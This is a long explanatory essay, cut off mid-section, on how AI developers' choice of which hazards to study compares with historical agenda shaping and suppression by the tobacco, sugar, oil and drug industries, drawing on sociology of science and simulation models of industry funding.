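# Undone science and the choice of which AI hazards developers study

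## What undone science means and how it differs from suppression

Undone science is a term from the sociology of science for research that people outside the laboratories want but that those with the money, data or authority to do it leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Sociologists developed the idea in studies of toxic chemicals, air pollution and cancer. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where the companies that train and sell the most capable models (the developers) hold much of what is needed to study those models' harms and do a growing share of that research themselves.

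A company can leave the public ignorant of a hazard through suppression or agenda shaping. Suppression means withholding, altering or delaying an existing finding, or silencing the people who made it. Agenda shaping means deciding which questions get staff, data and money, so that nobody ever makes the unwelcome finding. Suppression is more familiar, from scandals involving leaked memos and gagged scientists. It is harder to establish whether agenda shaping by AI developers now does more to distort what the public knows, because a study that nobody began has no results to leak.

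### The idea and its history

In *General Science and Technology Studies*, a guide to his own writings, David Hess traces his first detailed statement of the problem to an unpublished 1998 conference paper. The idea reached print four years later, when Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *Science Studies and Activism*, urged scholars of science to look at "roads not considered, projects not begun" as well as at the facts that scientists establish. One of their examples was chemistry. They argued that twentieth-century industry settled on hazardous processes more because of commercial pressures than because of the structure of matter, and that safer processes were available. Dry cleaners, for instance, could replace the solvent PERC with pressurised carbon dioxide, but hardly anyone outside a small circle of "green" chemists knew about such alternatives.

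They attribute undone science to cultural blind spots, the exclusion of affected people from science policy and the momentum of work already under way, and note that often no group has both the money for a topic and an interest in it. None of these causes requires anyone to act in bad faith. Hess's later accounts put more weight on conflict. He developed the idea in a 2007 book, *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*. *Undone Science*, a 2010 paper by Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues including Hess, describes his concern in that book as missing knowledge that could have helped a social movement confront an industrial or political elite. In a 2016 book, also called *Undone Science*, Hess defines undone science as a "systematically produced absence of knowledge", which suggests that somebody, or at least some arrangement, produces the absence.

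The definition that others tend to quote comes from a 2010 paper by Frickel and colleagues. Undone science is research that social movements and other civil society organisations believe would benefit society broadly, but that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that because modern research is expensive and elites set the agenda for both public and private funders, what scientists study tends to follow the assumptions and interests of the privileged. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree, scientists keep some independence and some projects need no grant. Even when someone does the missing research, the results may carry a stigma and the researcher may lose standing.

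Under this definition, a gap in research is undone science only if somebody has noticed it. Hess's *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes undone science as a known unknown, as opposed to an unknown unknown, so a hazard that nobody has thought of yet isn't undone science, however serious it may be.

### What four disputes showed

Frickel and colleagues tested the concept of undone science on four studies, most of which relied on interviews and time spent with the people concerned. They call this work exploratory and leave open how far its lessons apply beyond health and the environment.

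Jeff Howard studied a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region of North America, where chemical plants had left persistent, toxic pollution. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, wanted industry to give up most major uses of chlorine. They argued that experience with chemicals such as DDT and PCBs justified presuming the entire class of chlorinated chemicals dangerous, and they wanted companies to bear the burden of proof. Regulators in both countries left that burden on the public, because they assessed one chemical at a time and restricted it only when a detailed calculation of risk showed harm.

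Each approach called for different research. Under the existing rules, government would test suspect chemicals and industry would go on developing chlorine products, but no one was specifically responsible for developing substitutes. Under the campaigners' rules, industry would develop the substitutes and would have to show that any chlorine chemical it wanted to keep was both essential and safe. The regulatory system therefore helped decide what counted as a research question, as well as weighing the evidence scientists produced. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry body, argued that "you have to look at each product's physical and chemical characteristics", and that doing otherwise would pass off nonsense as science.

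Howard also identified what he calls undoable science, which ordinary talk of research gaps conceals. There are tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products, too many to test with any realistic budget or method. Calls for more research on individual chemicals therefore sounded responsible but in practice helped preserve a system that could never finish its task. Chemists could have developed substitutes if they had had the people and the money. The campaigners lost and stopped promoting the proposal in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty required the phasing out of twelve persistent pollutants, all of them chlorinated, but its negotiators chose each one on its own well-documented record.

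Gwen Ottinger found that regulatory standards also shaped research on a smaller scale. Between 2001 and 2003 she volunteered with two groups, in California and Louisiana, that helped people living near refineries and chemical plants sample their own air. They used "buckets", cheap devices that draw in air for a few minutes and can therefore record peaks when a plant flares or has an accident. Officials who wanted a broad picture took 24-hour samples every sixth day. Experts gave the groups' results some weight because the samples were analysed by the regulators' own laboratory method. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, reported very high concentrations of toxic compounds, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002. But when campaigners announced that the air near another Louisiana refinery held 29 times the legal limit of benzene, experts rejected the comparison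 because the limit was an average over hours or a year, and a sample lasting a few minutes could not show a breach. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages. Although there were now far more data, the residents' question about how short peaks affected people's health went unanswered.

That case matters for AI, and I think for any industry, because a large research programme can still leave a question in its own area unstudied.

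The symposium *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* describes the same pattern more widely: the missing studies often exist alongside a much larger body of industry-funded work in support of a product's safety.

Outsiders do not always agree on what research is missing. Sahra Gibbon spent several years with a leading British breast cancer research charity and interviewed more than 45 of its fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff. Most of the women who raised money for it did not want to influence its research, and some thought it wrong to be "stepping on the toes of the scientists". Work on environmental causes of the disease stayed marginal, and only a minority of campaigners in the wider movement saw its absence as a problem.

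Frickel and colleagues borrow three terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross to describe such disagreements. Nonknowledge is a known gap that people think is worth filling. Negative knowledge is a known gap that people think is dangerous or not worth filling. Nescience is ignorance that nobody is aware of, and it is a precondition for surprise. The same gap can be nonknowledge to a campaigner and negative knowledge to a funder, so anyone who calls a piece of science "undone" is taking a side on whether someone should do it.

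Joanna Kempner's study showed that activists can also keep research from happening. She and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided because it was taboo or politically sensitive. Some who used animals described threatening letters and razor blades in envelopes, and one had settled on mice and fruit flies because work on primates would draw attention. Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because Alcoholics Anonymous had persuaded much of the public that only lifelong abstinence would work. Kempner chose her disciplines to show the range of such experiences, so the interviews don't show how common they are. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly affect companies. If one developer publishes an unflattering study of its own product and gets lawsuits and bad headlines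 for it, its rivals have a reason not to run the same study.

### One hazard question from start to finish

Writers on the subject often don't distinguish undone science from suppression. Raza's *Science as Social Struggle*, a review of Hess's 2016 book, groups unreported results with questions that nobody asked. Other scholars treat corporate influence as continuous. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) draws on 68 works to build a typology of that influence, and finds that eight corporate sectors repeatedly tried to influence science. This is a sensible way to study influence, but comparing agenda shaping with suppression requires separating the stages of influence.

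Before anyone can study whether people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day become lonelier, someone has to raise the question. A psychologist on the developer's staff might propose the study, or a charity might call for it. Agenda shaping mostly happens at this stage, and it need not involve a refusal. Managers may simply have hired no psychologists, or have given them other work. Alcohol researchers describe a similar process in research that companies fund outside their own walls. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* includes one scientist's complaint that the industry funds only certain kinds of issue and leaves many key questions alone, though this is an opinion rather than a measurement of what the industry funded. A company can also fund honest scientists whose methods already tend to suit it (industrial selection), or pay for accurate research that draws attention away from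 its product (industrial distraction).

Next, researchers gather data, probably by surveying the same users several times over some months and matching the answers to the conversations and activity logs that the developer keeps. Both kinds of distortion can occur when they analyze the data. A team that decides beforehand to report only the average user may miss harm to the heaviest users, much as a daily average of benzene misses the flare. That decision is agenda shaping, whatever the motive. If the same team looks at the heavy users, dislikes the result and switches to the average, the switch is suppression because it alters a finding.

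Suppression is easiest to recognise at publication, when a company can delay a paper, tone it down or withhold it. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives the example of drug companies that misrepresented or concealed clinical trial results, so that doctors prescribed on distorted evidence. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, a 2025 review of studies of internal company documents, lists selective reporting and the bullying of hostile experts among the chemical industry's methods.

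Last, other people check the result. If the developer publishes its finding on loneliness but keeps the logs private, it has suppressed nothing, yet outsiders cannot repeat the analysis or use the same data to answer follow-up questions. In effect, the company has influenced what outsiders study as well as what it studies itself.

An instruction not to collect data falls between agenda shaping and suppression. If the psychologist proposes the survey and a company lawyer advises against it because answers on file could turn up in court, there is no finding to withhold, so by strict definition this is agenda shaping. But the lawyer expects an unwelcome answer and gives the advice to prevent it, which is the motive for suppression. Former employees of Meta have accused its lawyers of giving advice of roughly this kind. An instruction also differs from ordinary agenda shaping because it can survive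 in an email or a witness's memory, while a question that no employee ever thought of leaves no record. Leaks and lawsuits will therefore reveal withheld results and explicit prohibitions more readily than neglect, and counts of published papers cannot distinguish a study that a company buried from one it never began.

### When a gap deserves the name

Most unasked questions are innocent. Woodhouse and colleagues point out that there are always more research questions than time to study them, and that since nobody has a formula for the right balance of research, no one can prove an allegation of imbalance conclusively. Without some further test, a critic could convict any company by listing what it has not studied. Four checks follow from the definitions and the disputes over chlorine and air:

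- People outside the developer asked for the work.
- Someone could have done it with realistic means.
- The developer held data or means that others lacked.
- The developer's interests help to explain the neglect.

Requiring that outsiders have asked for the research keeps critics from inventing a gap after the fact. But outsiders can only ask about hazards they suspect. If a developer's own staff notice a danger in the logs and drop the matter, there may be no public demand to study it, and a strict reading of the definition would miss one of the worst cases. Outsiders will also disagree about what to study. People who fear that AI will help someone build a weapon have different priorities from people who worry about teenagers using chatbots, and a developer that works hard on one group's concerns may look negligent to the other.

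Research counts as undone science only if it could feasibly be done. Nobody can test every conversation that a chatbot might have, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for failing to, but a developer could survey a sample of its users. Research also takes time. In a *Science* report summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argue that research on the harms of digital technology moves too slowly for governments and society to hold companies to account. Some gaps in knowledge of AI may come from that slowness rather than from any developer's decision.

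Developers' advantage over outside researchers depends on the question and on whether the model has been released. Before release, only the developer has the model unless it gives others access, so pre-deployment research depends almost entirely on developers. The public sees this research mainly through the system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Developers also write safety frameworks, policies that name the hazards they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. After release, outsiders can pay for access, survey users or ask volunteers to share their chats. Like the bucket air sampling in Louisiana, this post-deployment research is cheap and independent, but critics can object that the sample is not representative. Developers still hold the full usage data and have the staff who know how the system works and the computing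 power to run large experiments on it. This gives them a considerable advantage in studying loneliness among heavy users, but perhaps only a slight one in studying jobs, because employers and statistical offices hold much of the relevant data.

Interest is the hardest of the four to establish, because neglect can have more ordinary causes. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* attributes a loss of variety in AI research partly to economies of scale, which reward companies for building on what already works, and Woodhouse and colleagues would add momentum. Without a memo stating the motive, the strongest evidence is a comparison. If a developer uses its logs to show how much time its product saves at work, but never to study people in distress, the cost of getting the data cannot explain the difference. Privacy concerns or the difficulty of measuring distress might explain it,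 and a fair critic has to rule those out before concluding that the reason is self-interest.

The checks separate two demands in the chlorine dispute that were easy to confuse. Testing every chlorinated chemical fails the feasibility check, however many people wanted it. Developing substitutes passes all four checks: campaigners had asked for them, chemists could have worked on them, the industry had the money and laboratories, and its income came from chlorine.

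## What internal documents showed about tobacco, sugar and oil companies

For a few older industries, researchers have memos that state the motive. Lawsuits and university archives have opened the files of tobacco and sugar companies in particular, and historians have used them to trace what the companies knew and which studies they paid for. This record gives a baseline for judging AI developers. Choosing which questions get studied would be a new practice if the older companies mostly hid findings, but not if they also chose the questions.

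### Tobacco

Outsiders had published the most damaging result about cigarettes before the companies organised a response, so the companies could not withhold it. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, persuaded the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

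Hill's firm, Hill & Knowlton, advised the companies to say that more research was needed rather than deny the findings. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, the committee looked for other explanations of cancer instead of exploring the link with smoking. Legg and colleagues list hormones and "nervous tension" among the causes the industry paid to have studied, and call this "safe" research. It was industrial distraction, since even a careful study of hormones would not show whether smoking caused cancer. The grants also won the industry friends in universities. The historian Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry's programme for creating a scientific controversy depended on giving academics a conflict of interest.

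The industry also publicised research it had no part in. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes pamphlets that a tobacco-funded research committee sent every two months in the 1950s to hundreds of thousands of journalists, doctors and policymakers. The pamphlets reported studies that had found no link between tobacco and cancer. Dozens of such studies existed, because some well-run studies will miss a real effect by chance, but hundreds of others had found the link. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels, a public health professor at George Washington University, recalled an industry newsletter with the headline "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". This tactic distorted public knowledge without withholding findings or choosing research questions, so it is neither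 suppression nor agenda shaping as defined earlier. A comparison that looks only for hidden results and missing studies will miss it.

At the same time, the companies suppressed what they knew. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of two cigarette companies' presence at scientific events, whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed that the companies knew about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, and concealed both the potential toxicity of their products and the addictiveness of nicotine. One of their internal memos contained the line "Doubt is our product".

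From the 1970s the industry did much the same with second-hand smoke. The European Environment Agency says the industry influenced how data on the risk were collected, interpreted and disseminated. The settlement that ended the main American lawsuits in 1998 required the industry to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and two related bodies, and in 2006 a court barred American companies from recreating them. Making the companies publish their files would have dealt with the hidden findings, but closing the Council also took away a means of choosing which questions were studied.

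### Sugar and tooth decay

The sugar industry faced a similar difficulty with teeth, because dentists already knew that sugar rotted them. Its research body, the Sugar Research Foundation, acknowledged this in its 1950 annual report, and noted that until recently most dentists had thought the only practical remedy was to restrict carbohydrates, especially sugar. In an unusually plain written statement of agenda shaping, the foundation said its own aim was to control decay by "methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

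*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) traces this aim through 319 documents in the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had sat on the foundation's scientific advisory board. Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation gave $12,000 to Project 269, a British project with a budget of $120,000 a year, funded mostly by chocolate and confectionery companies. Its leader, Bertram Cohen, used monkeys to work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that would break up dental plaque. According to a 1968 newspaper report, one idea was to mix the enzyme with raw sugar and put it on desserts. The research was legitimate. Federal researchers had tried both approaches in rodents, and the enzymes had shown some promise, though the vaccine had failed in hamsters. But either product would have let people go on eating as much sugar as before.

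The foundation had more influence over public money. In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency, began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. The next year its advisory council chose three areas to emphasise: making mouth bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride and changing people's diets. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the agency, was already developing an animal test to compare how much decay different foods caused. It was likely to show that foods containing sucrose (table sugar) caused the most.

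In 1968 the foundation, by then reorganised and renamed, moved its headquarters close to the National Institutes of Health, of which the dental institute was part. Its new president, Philip Ross, had once run a grants section there. In October 1969, while the agency's steering committee was setting priorities, the foundation convened its own panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the committee's nine members. The foundation then sent the agency a report. The agency's 1971 call for research incorporated 78% of that report, according to a line-by-line comparison by Kearns and colleagues that counted both copied and paraphrased text. The programme's priorities covered fluoride, bacteria and food additives that might offset the harm from sugar, but not ways to get people to eat less of it.

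This case passes most of the checks for undone science. The agency's own advisers had wanted work on diet, Stephan had a method, and documents recorded the industry's interest. It fits the check on data and means less well, because the government had its own money and laboratories. The industry's advantage was its access to the people making the decisions. AI developers may have similar influence, and anyone who looks only at the research they fund would miss it.

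The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because eight government advisers sat on the foundation's panel and its report may partly have recorded what they already intended to do. Kearns and colleagues had documents from one side only and couldn't interview the people involved. They describe the outcome as an alignment of research agendas, which seems about right. They also call the programme a missed opportunity. It failed to reduce tooth decay significantly, but nobody can know how a programme aimed at sugar would have done.

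### Sugar and heart disease

The best-known sugar case is also the most disputed. Kearns, Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, all at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016) that the Sugar Research Foundation sponsored its first heart disease project in 1965, a literature review by Harvard nutrition scientists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. The review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* puts the payment, which the scientists never publicly disclosed, at $48,000 in 2016 dollars.

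The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that the evidence did not support so large a claim. Just before the sugar industry approached them, the Harvard group had completed a study showing that saturated fat raised cholesterol while sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. After hearing of the result, the sugar industry paid the scientists to review the literature and develop their theories. Journals did not then require authors to disclose such funding, and the American Heart Association was already advising people to limit saturated fat. The dairy and egg industries also helped fund John Yudkin, the leading advocate of the opposing theory that sugar caused heart disease.

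In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied that the Harvard reviewers had judged the evidence against sugar more harshly than the other evidence. They also denied having concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". Johns and Oppenheimer pointed to remarks the group had made to journalists, including one that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades", and added that nobody had produced evidence that the review would have come out differently without the money.

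That last point is a persuasive defence of the scientists, who had published results that hurt one sponsor and believed what they wrote for the next, but it is a poorer defence of the sponsor. The Zocalo Public Square essay treats the episode as industrial selection, in which the sugar industry found researchers who already blamed fat and paid them to say more. On that account, the money need not have changed anything the review said, but without it the review might not have existed. Asking whether funding corrupted an author tests for something like suppression and will nearly always miss agenda shaping.

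Still, evidence that a company selected its scientists doesn't show that the selection changed what the public believed. In the sugar case, the dairy industry funded key studies supporting the theory that blamed fat, most experts already held that theory, and companies with opposite interests were funding both sides. The tobacco industry had no rival of comparable size with a commercial reason to prove that cigarettes were dangerous. When industries compete over which product is to blame, their research agendas may partly cancel out, at least on questions where their interests conflict.

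Kearns and colleagues say in their 2018 letter that later, in the 1970s, the foundation stopped funding a line of research and failed to disclose its preliminary data. The data had strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and that high triglycerides are a risk factor for heart disease. Johns and Oppenheimer's reply does not dispute this. The foundation thus suppressed the existing data and also stopped funding work that could have produced better data.

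### Oil, talc and diesel

Oil companies are the clearest example of companies asking a question and answering it correctly. Michaels told the National Academies workshop that internal papers from fossil fuel companies showed a "tremendously accurate understanding" of what greenhouse gas emissions would do. The same companies funded groups that told the public the science was unsettled. Agenda shaping explains little of this, because the companies had done the research or at least understood it. The distortion came from the gap between what they knew and what they paid others to say. But Michaels was summarising the papers in a talk, and his account does not establish which results a company kept to itself and which were already in scientific journals.

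His account of asbestos concerns talcum powder. He was an unpaid witness in a Missouri case that 22 women with ovarian cancer brought against Johnson & Johnson, and he had access to the company's documents. He says the company learned of asbestos in its talc in 2000, kept selling the powder, and worked with trade associations to persuade the American government not to label talc products as potentially carcinogenic. The jury awarded the women more than $4 billion, which was later cut by about half.

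Some companies tried to undermine other people's research. Michaels described diesel engine manufacturers who tried to impede a study by epidemiologists at two federal institutes of lung cancer in miners working alongside diesel engines. The epidemiologists published anyway, and the industry's consultants then reanalysed the raw data with different parameters, which can turn a positive result into a negative one.

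Companies seem to have hidden hazards that only they knew about and directed attention elsewhere when a hazard was already public. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about nicotine but responded to published cancer studies by funding research on hormones. The sugar foundation kept quiet about its triglyceride data but paid for work on a tooth decay vaccine when everyone knew that sugar harmed teeth. The oil companies fit this pattern less well, and a handful of cases can't establish a rule. If the pattern holds, the balance between suppression and agenda shaping depends on how much outsiders can find out, which varies considerably from one AI hazard to another.

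### Reviews across many industries

Two reviews come close to counting cases, which might show which practice was more common. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three medical and scientific databases for studies of how company sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and found 36 published up to September 2017. Nineteen compared research topics by type of sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour work on things it can sell. Seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers.

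*Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (Medical Xpress, 2018), a University of Sydney press release, reports that medical companies tend to fund studies of drugs and devices. Food companies fund more studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than of whole diets. The internal documents describe companies setting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from litigation, and spreading those agendas through conferences and committees. Researchers who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set agendas, and their views tended to match whether they accepted its funding.

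The review shows that agenda shaping is widespread, but it can't show that agenda shaping matters more than suppression, because Fabbri and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with sponsors' influence on methods, results or conclusions. Drug companies unsurprisingly fund drug trials, and Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said "it is self-evident industries will fund research on their own products". Harm to public knowledge depends on whether anyone else then pays for the other questions. The review's comparisons of topics can't show this, because they record only who funded what at one time.

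Legg and colleagues' typology is wider in scope, with five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. The tobacco industry used all 19 of the narrower strategies and the gambling industry used ten. Gambling companies may interfere less, or researchers may just have less evidence about them, since studies of gambling are more recent and no court has opened that industry's files on a similar scale.

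The typology by Legg and colleagues groups a form of suppression with a form of agenda shaping. One strategy covers both doing "risky" research in secret, so that a company can bury a bad result, and preventing that research from happening at all. A separate strategy covers control over what gets published. Legg and colleagues found that companies often use these strategies together and that they reinforce one another, with safe studies done in public and risky ones in private. The typology records whether an industry used a tactic, but not how often or with what effect. The sample could not have supported such measures anyway, because experts recommended 27 of the 68 publications and Legg and colleagues deliberately looked for more wherever their list had gaps.

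For decades, the tobacco industry both hid findings and chose which questions to study. In the sugar industry, evidence of agenda shaping appears in the 1950 annual report, some twenty years before the undisclosed triglyceride data. The older record therefore doesn't show that companies hid findings first and learned to choose the questions later.

### How long the evidence took to appear

The tobacco industry founded its research committee in 1954, and settlements in 1998 forced it to release its papers. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, puts the release at more than 70 million pages. The sugar papers took longer and came out by luck, without a lawsuit. Adams died in 1971, his papers went to the University of Illinois, and Kearns found them in 2010 with a Google search.

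*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* notes that tobacco companies still withhold some documents under legal privilege, including drafts of presentations to the committee they were trying to influence. It adds that the written record alone can't prove that a company's efforts caused a particular outcome. The available files also provide little evidence of how an ordinary company treats research, because courts opened the files of industries whose products had already injured a great many people.

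*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examines industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, points out that outsiders can see from published papers that sponsored results favour the sponsor, but outsiders know how the industry achieved this only because its internal documents became public.

AI developers are at a much earlier stage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public has had about four years to learn how companies handle research on the harms of such products. In 1958, four years after the tobacco committee was founded, a historian could have judged it only by its public statements and its grantees' papers, because the memos did not become public for another forty years.

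## Models of how accurate research can mislead

Company memos can reveal a motive, but usually only decades later. Philosophers of science have worked faster by building simple mathematical models to test whether honest, accurate research could still leave the public with a false belief. These models can't show that any particular company misled anyone, but they show what conditions would have to hold for accurate research to mislead, and those conditions can be compared with what is known about AI. One model covers industrial selection, in which a company chooses the scientists, and another covers industrial distraction, in which it chooses which cause they study.

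### Choosing the scientists

Scientists who take company money often say that it has never changed their results, and they may well be right. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a field can still go wrong if its scientists use different methods, the most productive of them gain the most influence, and a company can choose whom to fund.

Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent deaths. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, also warned that the drugs could make the rhythm worse, and thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, measured how well a drug suppressed the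 irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers had Morganroth chair a conference they organised on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. One speaker argued that measuring whether the drugs prevented deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not present. When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not have to change his mind to keep his funding, since he recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978. By then researchers with no industry money were using those methods too.

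A trial that began in 1987 counted deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. The investigators gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and gave 743 others a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*).

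Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. That figure is much less certain than the trial result. Karakasis and colleagues point out that most of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the previous month and that many had weakened hearts, so the result does not apply to everyone who took the drugs. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. But measuring only irregular beats couldn't show whether the drugs saved more people than they killed.

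Many of the industry-funded researchers later played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. This supports Holman and Bruner's view that they were honest. It also shows that a field can correct this kind of error once somebody pays for the slow, expensive study.

### Inside the simulation

We can't rule out from the history that the money swayed researchers without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore adapted a computer simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman so that funding had no direct effect on anyone's judgement.

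Twenty simulated scientists choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. In each round, every scientist tries the option she believes is better, then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. She does this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

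Holman and Bruner add the three conditions as follows:

- **Varied methods.** Each scientist has her own success rates for the two options, scattered at random around the true ones. Somebody who counts a calmer heartbeat as a success might see the drug work 52% of the time, while a colleague who counts survival sees 40%.
- **Rewards for productivity.** Scientists start out running between 50 and 100 trials a round. Now and then one of them leaves, and her replacement copies the methods of someone already in the field. A scientist who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.
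- **A funder who picks.** The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose methods make the drug look good enough, which in one set of runs meant a success rate above 48%. The money leaves her methods and beliefs alone.

Even without a company, the group became less likely to settle on the better option as methods grew more varied, because more scientists happened to use methods that made the drug look better than it was. Company funding reduced that likelihood further, and more funding reduced it more. If all the scientists used the same methods, company funding had no such effect, because the company had no reason to favor some scientists over others.

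Public funding can make the bias worse if it rewards productivity. Suppose that two scientists each run 70 trials a round, and a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75. A drug company likes one scientist's methods and pays for 20 more trials, so she now runs 90 and qualifies for the public grant. If the grant pays for another 20, she runs 110 trials to her colleague's 70, and a newcomer choosing between them will copy her 61% of the time. Holman and Bruner found that an agency that rewarded productivity damaged the group's accuracy, while one that ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity improved it significantly. Many of the industry-funded researchers in the heart drug case also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

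Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, criticise the assumption that a company knows each scientist's success rate in advance, since neither a funder nor the scientist could know this. In their own simulation, the company learns from results round by round and can still pull the group towards the wrong answer. They also doubt that a public agency could reliably tell which work a company had funded, because scientists' disclosures are patchy. Giving out some of the money at random worked well in their simulation and doesn't require the agency to know anything about the scientists.

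*Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) argues that drug approval rules already limit industry's influence by narrowing the range of methods. That protection is probably weaker for AI, because researchers have not settled how to measure chatbots' effects on people, including whether to follow users for weeks or years and whether to study average users or the heaviest ones. The more reasonable methods there are, the more a company can achieve just by choosing among the researchers who use them.

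### Whether technology research meets the conditions

The closest evidence comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough for the journal's rules to call for disclosure. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had such a tie.

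Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so could companies seeking out scientists who are already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether prominence leads to industry ties or the other way around.

They also sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on platform dynamics. Papers on sharing misinformation received half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. If company money is responsible, it seems to have worked mainly by increasing the number of papers, much as it increases the number of trials in the simulation.

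There is less evidence on AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that company money and academic standing go together in this field as well. But company-funded scientists may be cited more because they have more computing power and so do more useful work, and citation counts don't show whether companies favoured particular methods.

A technology company can also select scientists by giving them data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which Meta opened its platform to academics. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta, they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". An AI developer could select scientists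 in the same way by offering usage data, early access to a model or free computing power, none of which would appear in a list of grants.

Holman and Bruner's simulation covers only scientists outside the company, whereas AI developers employ many of the relevant researchers. A developer can select researchers by hiring them, and it has more direct control because it can also tell them what to work on. The link to the rest of science may be weaker, because company staff don't usually train the next generation of academics. Still, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industry researchers quite often return to universities after years of publishing with data that nobody else had.

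### Coca-Cola and the rival cause

Coca-Cola has spent decades funding research on exercise. It paid for the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight, and it publicised studies linking inactivity to obesity whether or not it had funded them. Inactivity does contribute to obesity. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, criticised the company's influence on this research but did not accuse the scientists of fraud.

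*Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor 2024) uses causal models to explain what is wrong with this. These are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The simplest example in the paper is a person who is sneezing and may have either a cold or a pollen allergy. If he learns that the pollen count is high, he should think a cold less likely. Pollen doesn't prevent colds, but it accounts for the sneezing. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

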